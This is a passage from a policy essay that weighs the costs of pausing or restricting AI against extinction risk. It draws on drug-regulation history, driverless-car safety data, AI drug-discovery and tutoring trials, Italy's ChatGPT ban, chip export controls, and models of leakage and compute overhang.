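
0.9 × (1 + b)/2 > 0.5

This holds if b is above about 0.11, so a government should keep the agreement unless it thinks a world led by its rival would be less than about a ninth as good as one it led itself. A government that considers permanent rule by an authoritarian rival as bad as extinction should rush, even with these figures.

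### Comparing strategies by their risks

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares an international halt with three other strategies. Under a "light touch", companies develop AI with little government involvement. Under a "US national project", the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. Under a "threat of sabotage", countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them. The paper rates each strategy on four dangers, including "bad lock-in", a lasting harmful order such as a global dictatorship.

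| Strategy | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

If these ratings are right, the halt has the lowest or joint-lowest risk in every column, so one could prefer it without deciding how bad a war is compared with a dictatorship. But the ratings are the authors' judgements, and both authors belong to the MIRI team that drafted the treaty, so the ratings give the treaty no independent support.

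The comparison also leaves out the deaths that Bostrom counts. Barnett and Scher list the slower arrival of AI's benefits as a drawback of the halt, but don't rate it. Their ratings assume that the halt works, though they concede that it would be difficult to achieve. If some countries stopped and others secretly continued, the risks could be quite different. For now, they ask only that governments build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, before anyone decides whether to use it.

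### Imposed risks and withheld benefits

All these comparisons treat a death from AI and a death from disease as equally bad. Some supporters of restraint would consider the death from AI worse, because developers impose that risk on people who never agreed to it.

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift, and asks the family in the back whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane family would refuse. In August 2025 he compared this driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5, a new model. AI offers far more than five minutes, and nobody knows the true probability of disaster, but the driver at least asked the people he would put at risk, which Altman did not do.

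Accepting a risk once is also different from accepting it repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If 35 releases each carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct by the end.

The case against simply adding up deaths also draws on the common view that harming people is worse than failing to help them. A company whose AI kills people has harmed them, but one that decides not to build the AI has not harmed the patients it might have cured, because it never owed them a cure.

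This difference can change whether a delay is justified. In the earlier example, the delay causes 1,000 deaths by making a medicine late and saves an expected 800 lives by lowering the chance of extinction. If a death from AI counts as much as 1.25 deaths from a late medicine, the two sides are equal, and with any higher weight the delay is worthwhile.

The argument is stronger against a reckless developer than in favor of a government ban. A ban stops other people from helping, like holding back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns. Holding the lifeguard back may still be right if the lifeguard would have to drive through a crowd to reach the water, but deciding that requires comparing the danger to the crowd with the danger to the swimmer.

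A government also can't avoid choosing, because leaving companies alone is a policy too. Sunstein and Vermeule (2006), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argued that the distinction between acts and omissions is misleading when applied to governments. They thought that if the death penalty prevented more deaths than it caused, a serious commitment to the sanctity of life might require it. (Whether executions deter murder is disputed.) By the same reasoning, a government is responsible both for deaths caused by AI it allows and for deaths that AI it restricts would have prevented. This doesn't favour either allowing or restricting AI, but it does require the government to compare the two.

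*Killing in Good Conscience* objects that this reasoning would justify other injustices by the state as well as executions. A government that only compared totals might force a few healthy people into deadly medical experiments to save a larger number of patients. The objection has less force for AI policy, because neither a licence nor a ban is meant to kill anyone. A government can reasonably compare the deaths expected under each policy and still give extra weight to deaths caused by a company's risk-taking.

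### Who has agreed to what

Sick people have not consented to a delay either. A woman with incurable cancer might accept a large risk from AI for the chance of a cure, and a ban would take away that chance without her consent. If every policy needed everyone's consent, a government could neither allow advanced AI nor forbid it, which is the same paralysis Sunstein found in the strong precautionary principle.

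Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to surgery has a weakness. A patient can agree to a dangerous operation because the risk is hers, but she can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of eight billion other people. Her consent is therefore not enough to justify launching superintelligence, though this doesn't show that a government may delay her treatment without any consent.

Häggström asks for the public's collective consent rather than each person's, and has in mind elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He cites Hansson's point that this is not really informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. A vote would give the cancer patient and her healthy neighbour an equal say, but healthy people could still outvote those who can't wait. Exempting medical AI from a restriction would make this less unfair.

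In Shapira's debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark, an MIT professor who supports a ban, cited a poll in which 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. But someone can oppose a race and still want the technology soon, and Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population.

### Where the two views agree and part

Bostrom and the supporters of restraint discussed here agree that advanced AI might kill everyone and that delaying it has costs. None of them proposes giving up superintelligence forever. They also want some way to stop. Bostrom advises being ready to pause before a wide release, Barnett and Scher want an off switch, and Carlsmith speaks of "building the brakes".

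They disagree, or are unsure, about several matters of fact:

- How fast waiting makes AI safer. Carlsmith expects at least a few years of worthwhile progress, while Scher and colleagues think the work may take decades.
- When safety research works best. Bostrom expects the fastest progress once developers have a system ready to launch, and Ball, who opposes a ban, argued in the debate with Tegmark that researchers must build at least large parts of a system to learn whether it is safe. Scher and colleagues would stop earlier, because once a dangerous system exists, governments must control its use as well as its training.
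- How many of the benefits, especially in medicine, narrower AI could provide during a halt.
- How likely war, engineered disease or permanent authoritarian rule would be during a halt, compared with continued development.
- Whether governments could enforce a halt, and whether they would end it once it had done its work.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts:

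- Whether people who will exist only if humanity survives count as much as people alive today.
- How much a benefit loses in value when it comes later.
- Whether a death from a risk that someone else imposed is worse than a death from a disease that AI might have cured.
- Whether developers need the public's consent to go ahead, governments need it to stop them, or both do.

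## How to count forgone benefits

The estimated number of lives lost to a one-year pause on AI depends on which benefits are counted. Crediting future AI with preventing every death gives about 62 million, the number of people who die each year, while counting only patients now taking an AI-designed medicine gives a number near zero. Neither estimate is much use to a government, and five counting rules help to find a better one.

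### Five counting rules

Suppose a company forecasts that its next AI models will lead to medicines that save 100,000 lives a year. A new law delays the models by two years, and the company says this will cost 200,000 lives. (The case and its figures are invented.)

*The baseline is what would happen without the restriction.* If the company would have spent six months testing the models anyway, the law adds only 18 months of delay, and the loss falls to 150,000 lives.

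*An analysis should separate delayed benefits from lost ones.* An 18-month delay loses 18 months of the medicines' benefit, not all the lives they would save. A permanent ban might lose far more, though even that loss ends if somebody finds the same medicines another way. The deaths from a delay may also come long after it. If the medicines need eight years of trials, a law that expired in the 2020s causes deaths in the late 2030s.

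The forgone benefit includes only the part that depends on the restricted systems. If the full benefit is 150,000 lives saved, and models that are already available could deliver 60 per cent of it, the restriction puts only the other 40 per cent, or 60,000 lives, at risk.

*Subtract what other means would supply.* Chemists working without AI might provide a quarter of what remains just as soon, which leaves 45,000.

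*Speculative benefits should meet the same standard of evidence as speculative harms.* The company's figure is only a forecast. If one such forecast in five comes true, the expected loss is 9,000 lives. A government that discounts the medicines in this way must also discount the catastrophe it fears, and an opponent of the restriction who dismisses human extinction as speculation can't count a cure for ageing that nobody has developed.

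Put together, the rules give:

expected loss = yearly benefit × years of added delay × share that needs the restricted systems × share that nothing else would supply × probability that the forecast is right

In the example, this is 100,000 × 1.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 9,000. That is less than a twentieth of the company's claim but still a lot of people, and the law would have to prevent at least as much harm to be worthwhile. The rules can also raise an estimate. For example, if the delay breaks up a research team that takes a year to reassemble, the true delay is longer than the one in the law.

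### What drug approval teaches

For decades, governments have delayed new medicines to find out whether they are safe and work. Around 1960, a sedative called thalidomide caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the drug's maker for better evidence. In 1962, Congress tightened the rules and required companies to prove that new drugs work.

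Critics soon argued that the stricter rules were killing people. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many drugs reached British patients years before American ones, a gap that became known as the "drug lag". He estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Propranolol, a related drug, was already on sale in the United States, and a large trial later found that it prevented deaths after heart attacks. Few doctors had the evidence to use propranolol that way in the 1970s, so the delay in practolol may well have led to deaths. The forgone benefit was practolol's benefit minus its harms and minus the benefit propranolol could have provided instead.

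The economist Dale Gieringer attempted a fuller count in 1985 for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He compared the FDA with foreign regulators, which is more useful than comparing it with no regulator. He estimated that the FDA's delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, while its extra caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. Even the lowest estimate of deaths exceeds the highest estimate of casualties prevented, but only by a factor of about two.

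From 1992, drug companies paid fees that allowed the FDA to hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from the faster approvals, and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. This is good evidence for reviewing the same test results faster, but much weaker evidence about the effects of approving drugs after fewer tests. A government that makes AI companies wait for an assessment could similarly reduce delays by hiring enough assessors.

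How strict a drug trial should be depends on the disease. Regulators can approve a useless drug or reject a good one, and for a trial of a given size, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. By convention, a trial has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a drug that does nothing. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated what that chance should be to minimise total harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most people who get it and has few treatments, it was 24 to 28 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent. By their calculation, the usual standard was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

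Officials have little reason to make such adjustments, because deaths from an approved drug are easy to trace. Deaths from delay, such as those in the queues that the chatbot ban lengthened, are rarely easy to trace. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency approved but, as far as he could find, had never investigated a failure to approve one.

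People harmed by regulatory delay sometimes protest. In 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental drugs, and the agency later sped up access. Those activists knew which drugs they wanted, but nobody can demand a medicine that a delayed AI model would have discovered, so the people who needed it would be harder to identify than any victims of delay the FDA has dealt with. This is a reason to look for them carefully, but it isn't evidence of how many there are. The people protected by caution can be just as hard to identify, as were the American children whom Kelsey's caution protected from thalidomide.

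### Driverless cars

*Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the think tank RAND, uses a model to compare policies for introducing driverless cars across 500 scenarios. One policy let people buy the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The others required the cars to be 75 or 90 per cent safer. Waiting for the higher standards never reduced deaths in the long run, and in the worst cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

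The size of that loss depends on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are on the road, so that selling slightly safer cars today also brings forward the much safer cars of later years. If the cars improved just as fast in private testing, waiting would lose only the small early gain.

Researchers no longer have to rely on a model, because the driverless taxi company Waymo has published crash data for about 220.6 million miles travelled without a human driver in five American urban areas up to March 2026. It calculates that its cars had 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 94 per cent. That implies about 3 crashes instead of 50. The cars also had 82 per cent fewer crashes that set off an airbag.

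The cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this prevents one serious crash every eight days. At that rate, a one-year ban in those five areas would lead to about 45 more serious crashes.

Waymo has an interest in these results, although the research has passed peer review. The cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped, so the results may not hold for country roads (Quartz, 2026). The results also can't establish how many deaths the cars prevent. American drivers cause a little more than one death per 100 million miles, so they would have caused only two or three over this distance. And some passengers would otherwise have taken a train, which is safer than an ordinary car, so the ban would reduce their safety less, or not at all.

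Still, moderate errors wouldn't erase a 94 per cent reduction. Waymo's cars already reduce serious crashes by more than the strictest threshold that Kalra and Groves considered for deaths. The company got there through years of testing with human safety drivers and by launching in one city after another, so its success doesn't prove that mass sales in 2017 would have been wise. But a city that keeps such cars out today gives up a measured benefit.

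Delaying more powerful general-purpose models would not take these cars off the road, so opponents of a delay can't count the 45 crashes against it.

### AI in medicine

The hoped-for benefits are much larger in medicine, but the evidence is thinner. At the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from scratch. One of the most advanced candidates was rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to tell whether patients live longer. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill discovered using physics simulation and machine learning, had already succeeded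 in two large late-stage trials.

A 2024 analysis by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. This was well above the industry's usual rate. In the second phase, which gives the first real indication of whether a drug works, about 40 per cent succeeded, which is roughly normal, though only ten or so drugs had got that far. So AI may already be better at designing safe molecules, but nobody has yet shown that it is better at finding effective ones.

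Even a perfect drug candidate has to go through clinical trials. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues found in 2016 that American drugs took an average of about eight years from the first test in humans to approval. If AI cut the work before human testing from five years to one, a new drug would take nine years instead of 13. Part of the trial period is spent waiting to see what happens to patients, which faster thinking can't shorten. Better AI might save time in other ways, for example by selecting patients who are more likely to respond.

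Trials also need patients, clinics and money. If AI already proposes more drugs than companies can afford to test, a one-year delay to stronger models might not reduce the number of drugs tested. Patients would then lose only the difference in benefit between the drugs companies test in the meantime and the better ones the stronger models would have suggested. That difference could be large if the stronger models were much better at predicting which drugs work, since most drugs that enter trials fail.

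AI can help patients sooner by finding new uses for old drugs. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used their AI system to identify baricitinib, an arthritis medicine, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. RECOVERY, a British trial with more than 8,000 hospital patients, later found that the drug reduced deaths by 13 per cent. Nearly all of those patients were also receiving steroids, so baricitinib added to the benefit of existing treatment. Doctors might have thought of baricitinib without AI, but probably not as quickly.

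Good evidence also supports using AI in breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29 per cent more cancers than pairs of radiologists reading scans in the usual way, with 44 per cent fewer readings. This system and the one that picked out baricitinib are both narrow tools, unlike the general models that most proposed pauses cover.

### Tutor trials and school bans

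The most direct evidence comes from schools, because researchers can give an AI tutor to some classes and not to others. The results conflict, and much of the difference may come from what the classes without the AI tutor were doing.

The best result in a school comes from a trial in Sierra Leone (Google and Fab AI, *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). It involved 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older. Half of the 48 mathematics classes were assigned to use Google's Gemini model in every second lesson for eight weeks, with pupils working in pairs, and the rest had standard lessons. Scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation ran the exams. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most, so the AI may have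 widened the gap between stronger and weaker pupils.

Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and the trial there tested a package of devices, structured lessons and AI. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) is a better guide for New York. It reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available at a click. Over a school year, their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more than those of pupils who had their usual remedial lessons, often with other mathematics software.

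Even this small gain may owe nothing to AI. Oreopoulos and Low point out that Khan Academy seems to produce similar gains per hour without it. The typical pupil sent the tutor no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and asked for help in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) isolated the AI's contribution by comparing the AI with ordinary learning software among more than 6,000 middle-school pupils. The most promising results came when the AI was part of a routine that required three correct answers in a row, but even then the improvement on a later test was only marginally significant.

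AI tutors can also do harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors at a large American university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than those without it. Across all courses the drop was 0.29, with weaker evidence. Students with the tutor also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The estimated loss was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university. Nearly three-quarters of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11 per cent were for practice or help preparing for tests.

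A larger university trial found the opposite. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design their own uses of AI, such as role-play with simulated clients or tutors that ask questions before giving answers. Classes started using the AI either immediately or a term later. Students who had it scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, mostly on supervised paper exams, though the true effect could plausibly be from 0.06 to 0.59.

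Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design their own tools. This is plausible, but they didn't compare those tools with a centrally designed tutor. Instructors in Liu and colleagues' trial could also choose the tutor's materials and teaching mode. The trials also used different measures. A final grade can fall because a student skipped assignments, whereas a supervised exam tests more directly what the student knows.

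A pupil's loss under a ban also depends on who else could help. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutor for students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Students learned equally well from AI and from humans. A child whose parents can pay for a tutor may therefore lose little when a school bans AI, while one with no other help could lose much more. Human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars a year per pupil, compared with about $15 for the Tennessee programme.

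New York and Los Angeles both blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and within months were moving towards allowing it (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026). Both districts have now imposed one-year moratoriums, and the one in Los Angeles covers about 378,000 pupils. In New York, officials are switching off the AI features in 38 programs that schools already use (Chalkbeat, *NYC's new school AI ban explained*, 2026). If the programs otherwise keep working, the Tennessee results suggest that middle-school pupils will lose little in mathematics.

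The moratorium may help some pupils. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study in which high-school pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version that gave guidance instead of answers avoided this harm, so a school could address the target risk without banning every AI tutor.

None of these trials included children below sixth grade, who are most of the children covered by New York's moratorium, and none tested whether AI helps pupils learn to write. Stanford's AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies that can separate cause from effect, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies tested AI for pupils in American schools, and none of the studies in the March review did.

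New York may not learn much from its own moratorium either. Officials have little hard data on how much pupils used AI before it, and new limits on screen time began in the same school year. But the policy allows AI pilots in some schools. If the city chose those schools at random from volunteers, it could compare their results with those of the volunteers not chosen and find out what the latter were missing.

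### Measured losses and forecast losses

Most restrictions with measured harms stop people from using AI that already works. A city that bans Waymo's cars can expect a greater number of serious crashes, and a hospital that refuses to use AI in breast screening can expect to miss more cancers. A university that banned all AI from its courses would give up gains like those Li and colleagues found, but also avoid losses like those Liu and colleagues found.

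Delaying stronger models, or banning superintelligence, mainly gives up benefits that are only forecast, because nobody can run a trial of a medicine that a future model might discover. These benefits still count, but past forecasts are a reason for caution. When Khan Academy launched its tutor in 2023, supporters predicted that such tools would transform education. Three years later, according to Oreopoulos and Low, Khan Academy's leaders called the tutor "a non-event" for most students. Driverless cars did become much safer than human drivers, but took longer to arrive than many of their developers had promised.

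Most benefits of existing models can continue while stronger ones are delayed. The tutor in the trial by Liu and colleagues ran on GPT-4o, and the pupils in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 Pro and then 3.0 Pro. Developers had already released all three models. Stronger models might not have helped much in Tennessee, where the main problem was that pupils rarely asked for help. A long delay would forgo greater benefits in medical research, because better predictions of which drugs work could save years and lives.

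How much of the benefit survives also depends on how lawmakers write the restriction. MIRI's draft treaty would spare existing models, but the Sanders and Casar bill's broad definition of superintelligence might cover some of them. A halt to new data centres would leave existing models legal but could make them scarcer and more expensive, and schools that can't afford human tutors would probably be among the first to stop using the models.

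## How to count AI work that moves elsewhere or resumes later

*Radical Optionality* raises the concern that overly strict rules could drive AI development to places with less oversight. Whether this would leave the world less safe than having no restriction depends on how much of the work moves and how dangerous it is there.

### The leakage formula

Let r be the risk from each unit of an activity, such as one large training run. The leakage rate L is the share of the restricted activity that reappears through displacement, and s is the risk from each unit that reappears. For each unit the restriction removes, total risk changes by:

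−r + L × s

The restriction backfires when L × s is greater than r.

Suppose the displaced work is twice as dangerous as the original, so s = 2r. If 40 per cent of it reappears, the change in risk is −r + 0.8r, so the restriction cuts the risk by 20 per cent. If 60 per cent reappears, the change is −r + 1.2r, and the restriction raises it by 20 per cent. The restriction breaks even at a leakage rate of 50 per cent.

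Displaced work can be less dangerous than the work the restriction stopped. A developer who moves to a country with few advanced chips may train weaker models, which would make s smaller than r. If s is no larger than r, displacement can make the restriction backfire only if more work reappears than the restriction stopped.

Averaging the risk across all displaced work can hide where most of it comes from. Suppose 30 per cent of the work moves to developers who are as careful as the original ones, and 10 per cent moves to developers who are five times as dangerous. The first group brings back 30 per cent of the original risk and the second brings back 50 per cent. A regulator should then worry more about the second group, though it does only a quarter of the displaced work.

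As with other side effects, only additional work counts, so a model that a Chinese company would have trained anyway is not leakage from an American pause. Suppose an American and a Chinese company each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent, and stopping the American company lowers it to 10 per cent even if the Chinese one carries on as before. The gain is smaller if both would fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in a method they share. At the extreme, if each company would cause a catastrophe whenever the other did, stopping only one would not reduce the risk.

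### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban late that month, after OpenAI responded to them. The ban was sudden and applied only to Italy, so researchers could compare Italians with their neighbours.

In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to study Italy's ban on ChatGPT. They compared Italian users with users in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 in all, over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. The ban had no significant effect on overall output, but Italians became less likely to close "issues", which are reported bugs and requests. Less experienced Italian users were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two working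 days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT often gave faulty code at the time, and beginners had trouble spotting the errors.

This paper replaced an earlier draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which had a much more dramatic result. The draft studied about 8,000 users. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a piece of software fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that Italian programmers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7 per cent. The studies measured different kinds of output, and none is a good guide to what programmers would lose without today's much stronger tools.

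The 2023 draft also has the best evidence of evasion. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 percentage points higher on Google's scale than the researchers' model predicted. Over the week, they averaged 21 points higher. Italians also used Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals its users' locations, about 10 per cent more. Their use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

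None of this gives a leakage rate, because people who search for a VPN may not use one, and nobody counted how many people kept using ChatGPT. Programmers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool that the ban didn't cover. That switch would be substitution rather than displacement, and it would carry its own privacy risks.

Evasion makes a ban's side effects look smaller too. If a third of the affected programmers got round the ban and lost nothing, an average fall of 8.7 per cent would mean a fall of about 13 per cent among the rest. So a small measured loss may mean that people could do without ChatGPT, or that many were still using it.

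In this case s was probably close to r, since someone who reached ChatGPT through a VPN still gave OpenAI personal data. Evasion could therefore cancel much of the ban's gain in privacy but was unlikely to reverse it. If OpenAI improved its privacy protections to get the ban lifted, people who had evaded the ban benefited too. The formula leaves out this kind of gain, which comes from making an activity safer rather than stopping it.

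### Chip controls

Chips are harder to move than web traffic, but the American controls have leaked too. After the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, the chip maker Nvidia designed the H800 to stay just within the limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The United States barred the H800 a year after the first controls, but smuggling continued. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide to calculate a precise leakage rate.

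Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad, which the November 2026 rule is meant to stop. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. If that forecast is right, renting had been undoing much of the controls' effect. But it is a company's forecast of its own losses, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

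The controls could slow Chinese AI for a few years but have much less effect after that. Chinese companies that can't get American chips have a stronger reason to buy from Huawei and other Chinese makers, which then use the revenue to develop better chips.

Chip controls can also reduce leakage from other restrictions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, to certify each country's rules for advanced AI. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. A developer that moved abroad to escape regulation would have trouble getting enough chips to continue.

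### What happens when the leader slows down

An American pause would also slow China, which weakens the common objection that China would overtake. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

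The leakage rate could therefore be negative for a while. If stopping ten units of American progress also prevented three units of Chinese progress, L would be −0.3, and total risk would fall by more than the risk of the American work alone.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds this effect into an economic model. At the start, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader halts. These figures don't independently confirm the group's estimate, because Gan set up the model to match it. The model does show why the advantage is temporary. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to copy and must rely more on its own research. If the follower also had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

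In this model, some restrictions on the leading country make a catastrophe there less likely but raise the risk for the world as a whole. Examples are a monthly ceiling on the risk of catastrophe and a rule that AI companies may use only older models for their own research. These restrictions slow the leader mostly in the late stages, when AI is most dangerous, which lets a racing follower catch up. Requiring companies to reserve computing power for customers and safety research can cause a similar delay but spreads it more evenly, so the effect on a rival can be quite different.

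### Company promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have written the displacement argument into their own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's adoption of its own measures depends partly on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

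Anthropic once promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In terms of the formula, it expected L × s to be large.

That reasoning can be correct for one company and still make everyone less safe. If several companies have such clauses, a single careless release could lead all of them to relax their safeguards. Each company also has a commercial reason to conclude that its rivals have already gone ahead. Because OpenAI has promised to announce any change, outsiders could challenge that conclusion, but they would need to know what safeguards the rival has.

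### Faster progress after a pause

Restricted work can also resume later in the same place. If companies keep making chips and building data centres during a pause, developers will have more computing power when it ends than when it began, and can move faster than before. This unused capacity is often called an *overhang*. The AI Futures Project warns that AI might advance very fast once an international agreement ended.

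*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when a pause raises or lowers the risk. The model follows one developer from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles research speed.

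The danger has two sources. *State hazard* comes from using an AI system of a given ability, so it builds up every month the system is in use. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. In the model, step hazard depends on how far AI advances but not on how fast.

Suppose the developer pauses for a year at the very start and learns nothing about safety. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so when research resumes, it goes twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause. The developer therefore finishes 5.2 months late instead of a full year late.

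Gan measures total danger by adding up the hazard over time. A total of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so 75 per cent corresponds to an H of 1.386. The year of waiting adds 0.028, which is small because the first model is not very dangerous. Afterwards the developer spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels, which removes 0.201. The change is:

0.028 − 0.201 = −0.173

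H falls to 1.213, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to about 70. So in this model the overhang makes a pause safer, even if nobody learns anything from it. If computing power did not grow, the developer couldn't catch up, and the pause would only add danger.

The benefit of a pause depends on when it begins. Later models are more dangerous to leave in use, so a later pause does more harm. The benefit and harm cancel out for a one-year pause that starts 12.8 months into the period. Any later pause raises the risk if researchers learn nothing from it.

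The result also depends on the assumption that speed doesn't make a given advance more dangerous. That assumption would be false if developers make more mistakes when they hurry or have less time to notice warning signs. Suppose monthly step hazard rose with the square of speed, so that making an advance twice as fast also made it twice as dangerous. The faster progress after the one-year pause would then add at least 0.24 to H. That is more than the 0.173 the pause subtracts, so even an early pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Gan acknowledges this weakness, and nobody has measured how the danger changes with speed.

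The model leaves out rivals and assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same rate during a pause. Some investors might stop paying for data centres that developers couldn't use for training, which would reduce the overhang. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. With a lower starting risk, the same changes in hazard would affect the probability differently.

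Most supporters of a pause expect people to learn something from it, and in the model this learning matters far more than the overhang. Gan assumes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Under that assumption, a one-year pause near the start, with the freed computing power going into safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 20 per cent. The 8.3 per cent figure is another judgement, and it depends on lessons from weaker models still applying to stronger ones.

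A regulator could also prevent a sprint after the pause by limiting the share of its chips a developer can use for research. If a developer used half its chips for research before the pause and has four times as much computing power afterward, it needs only an eighth of them to match its original pace. The rest could be used to serve customers or for safety research. The limit would have to shrink as computing power grew, and companies would have a strong reason to evade it.

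### Fourteen ways a pause can misfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AI's benefits. They fall into five groups.

| Mechanism | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Work moves to other hands | Less careful developers or states take it over; a national security exemption moves it to the military; countries cheat on an agreement |
| Work resumes too fast or never | Chips and better algorithms pile up and progress then explodes; a short pause becomes permanent |
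| The rules miss the danger | Companies tick boxes instead of reducing risk |
| Later restrictions become harder | The pause comes too early and looks pointless; people ignore the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave them lose credibility; some campaigners turn to extremism; AI companies unite against safety advocates |
| Other dangers grow | Countries compete harder over AI; a recession increases conflict; dangers that better AI could reduce last longer; enforcement leads towards totalitarian government |

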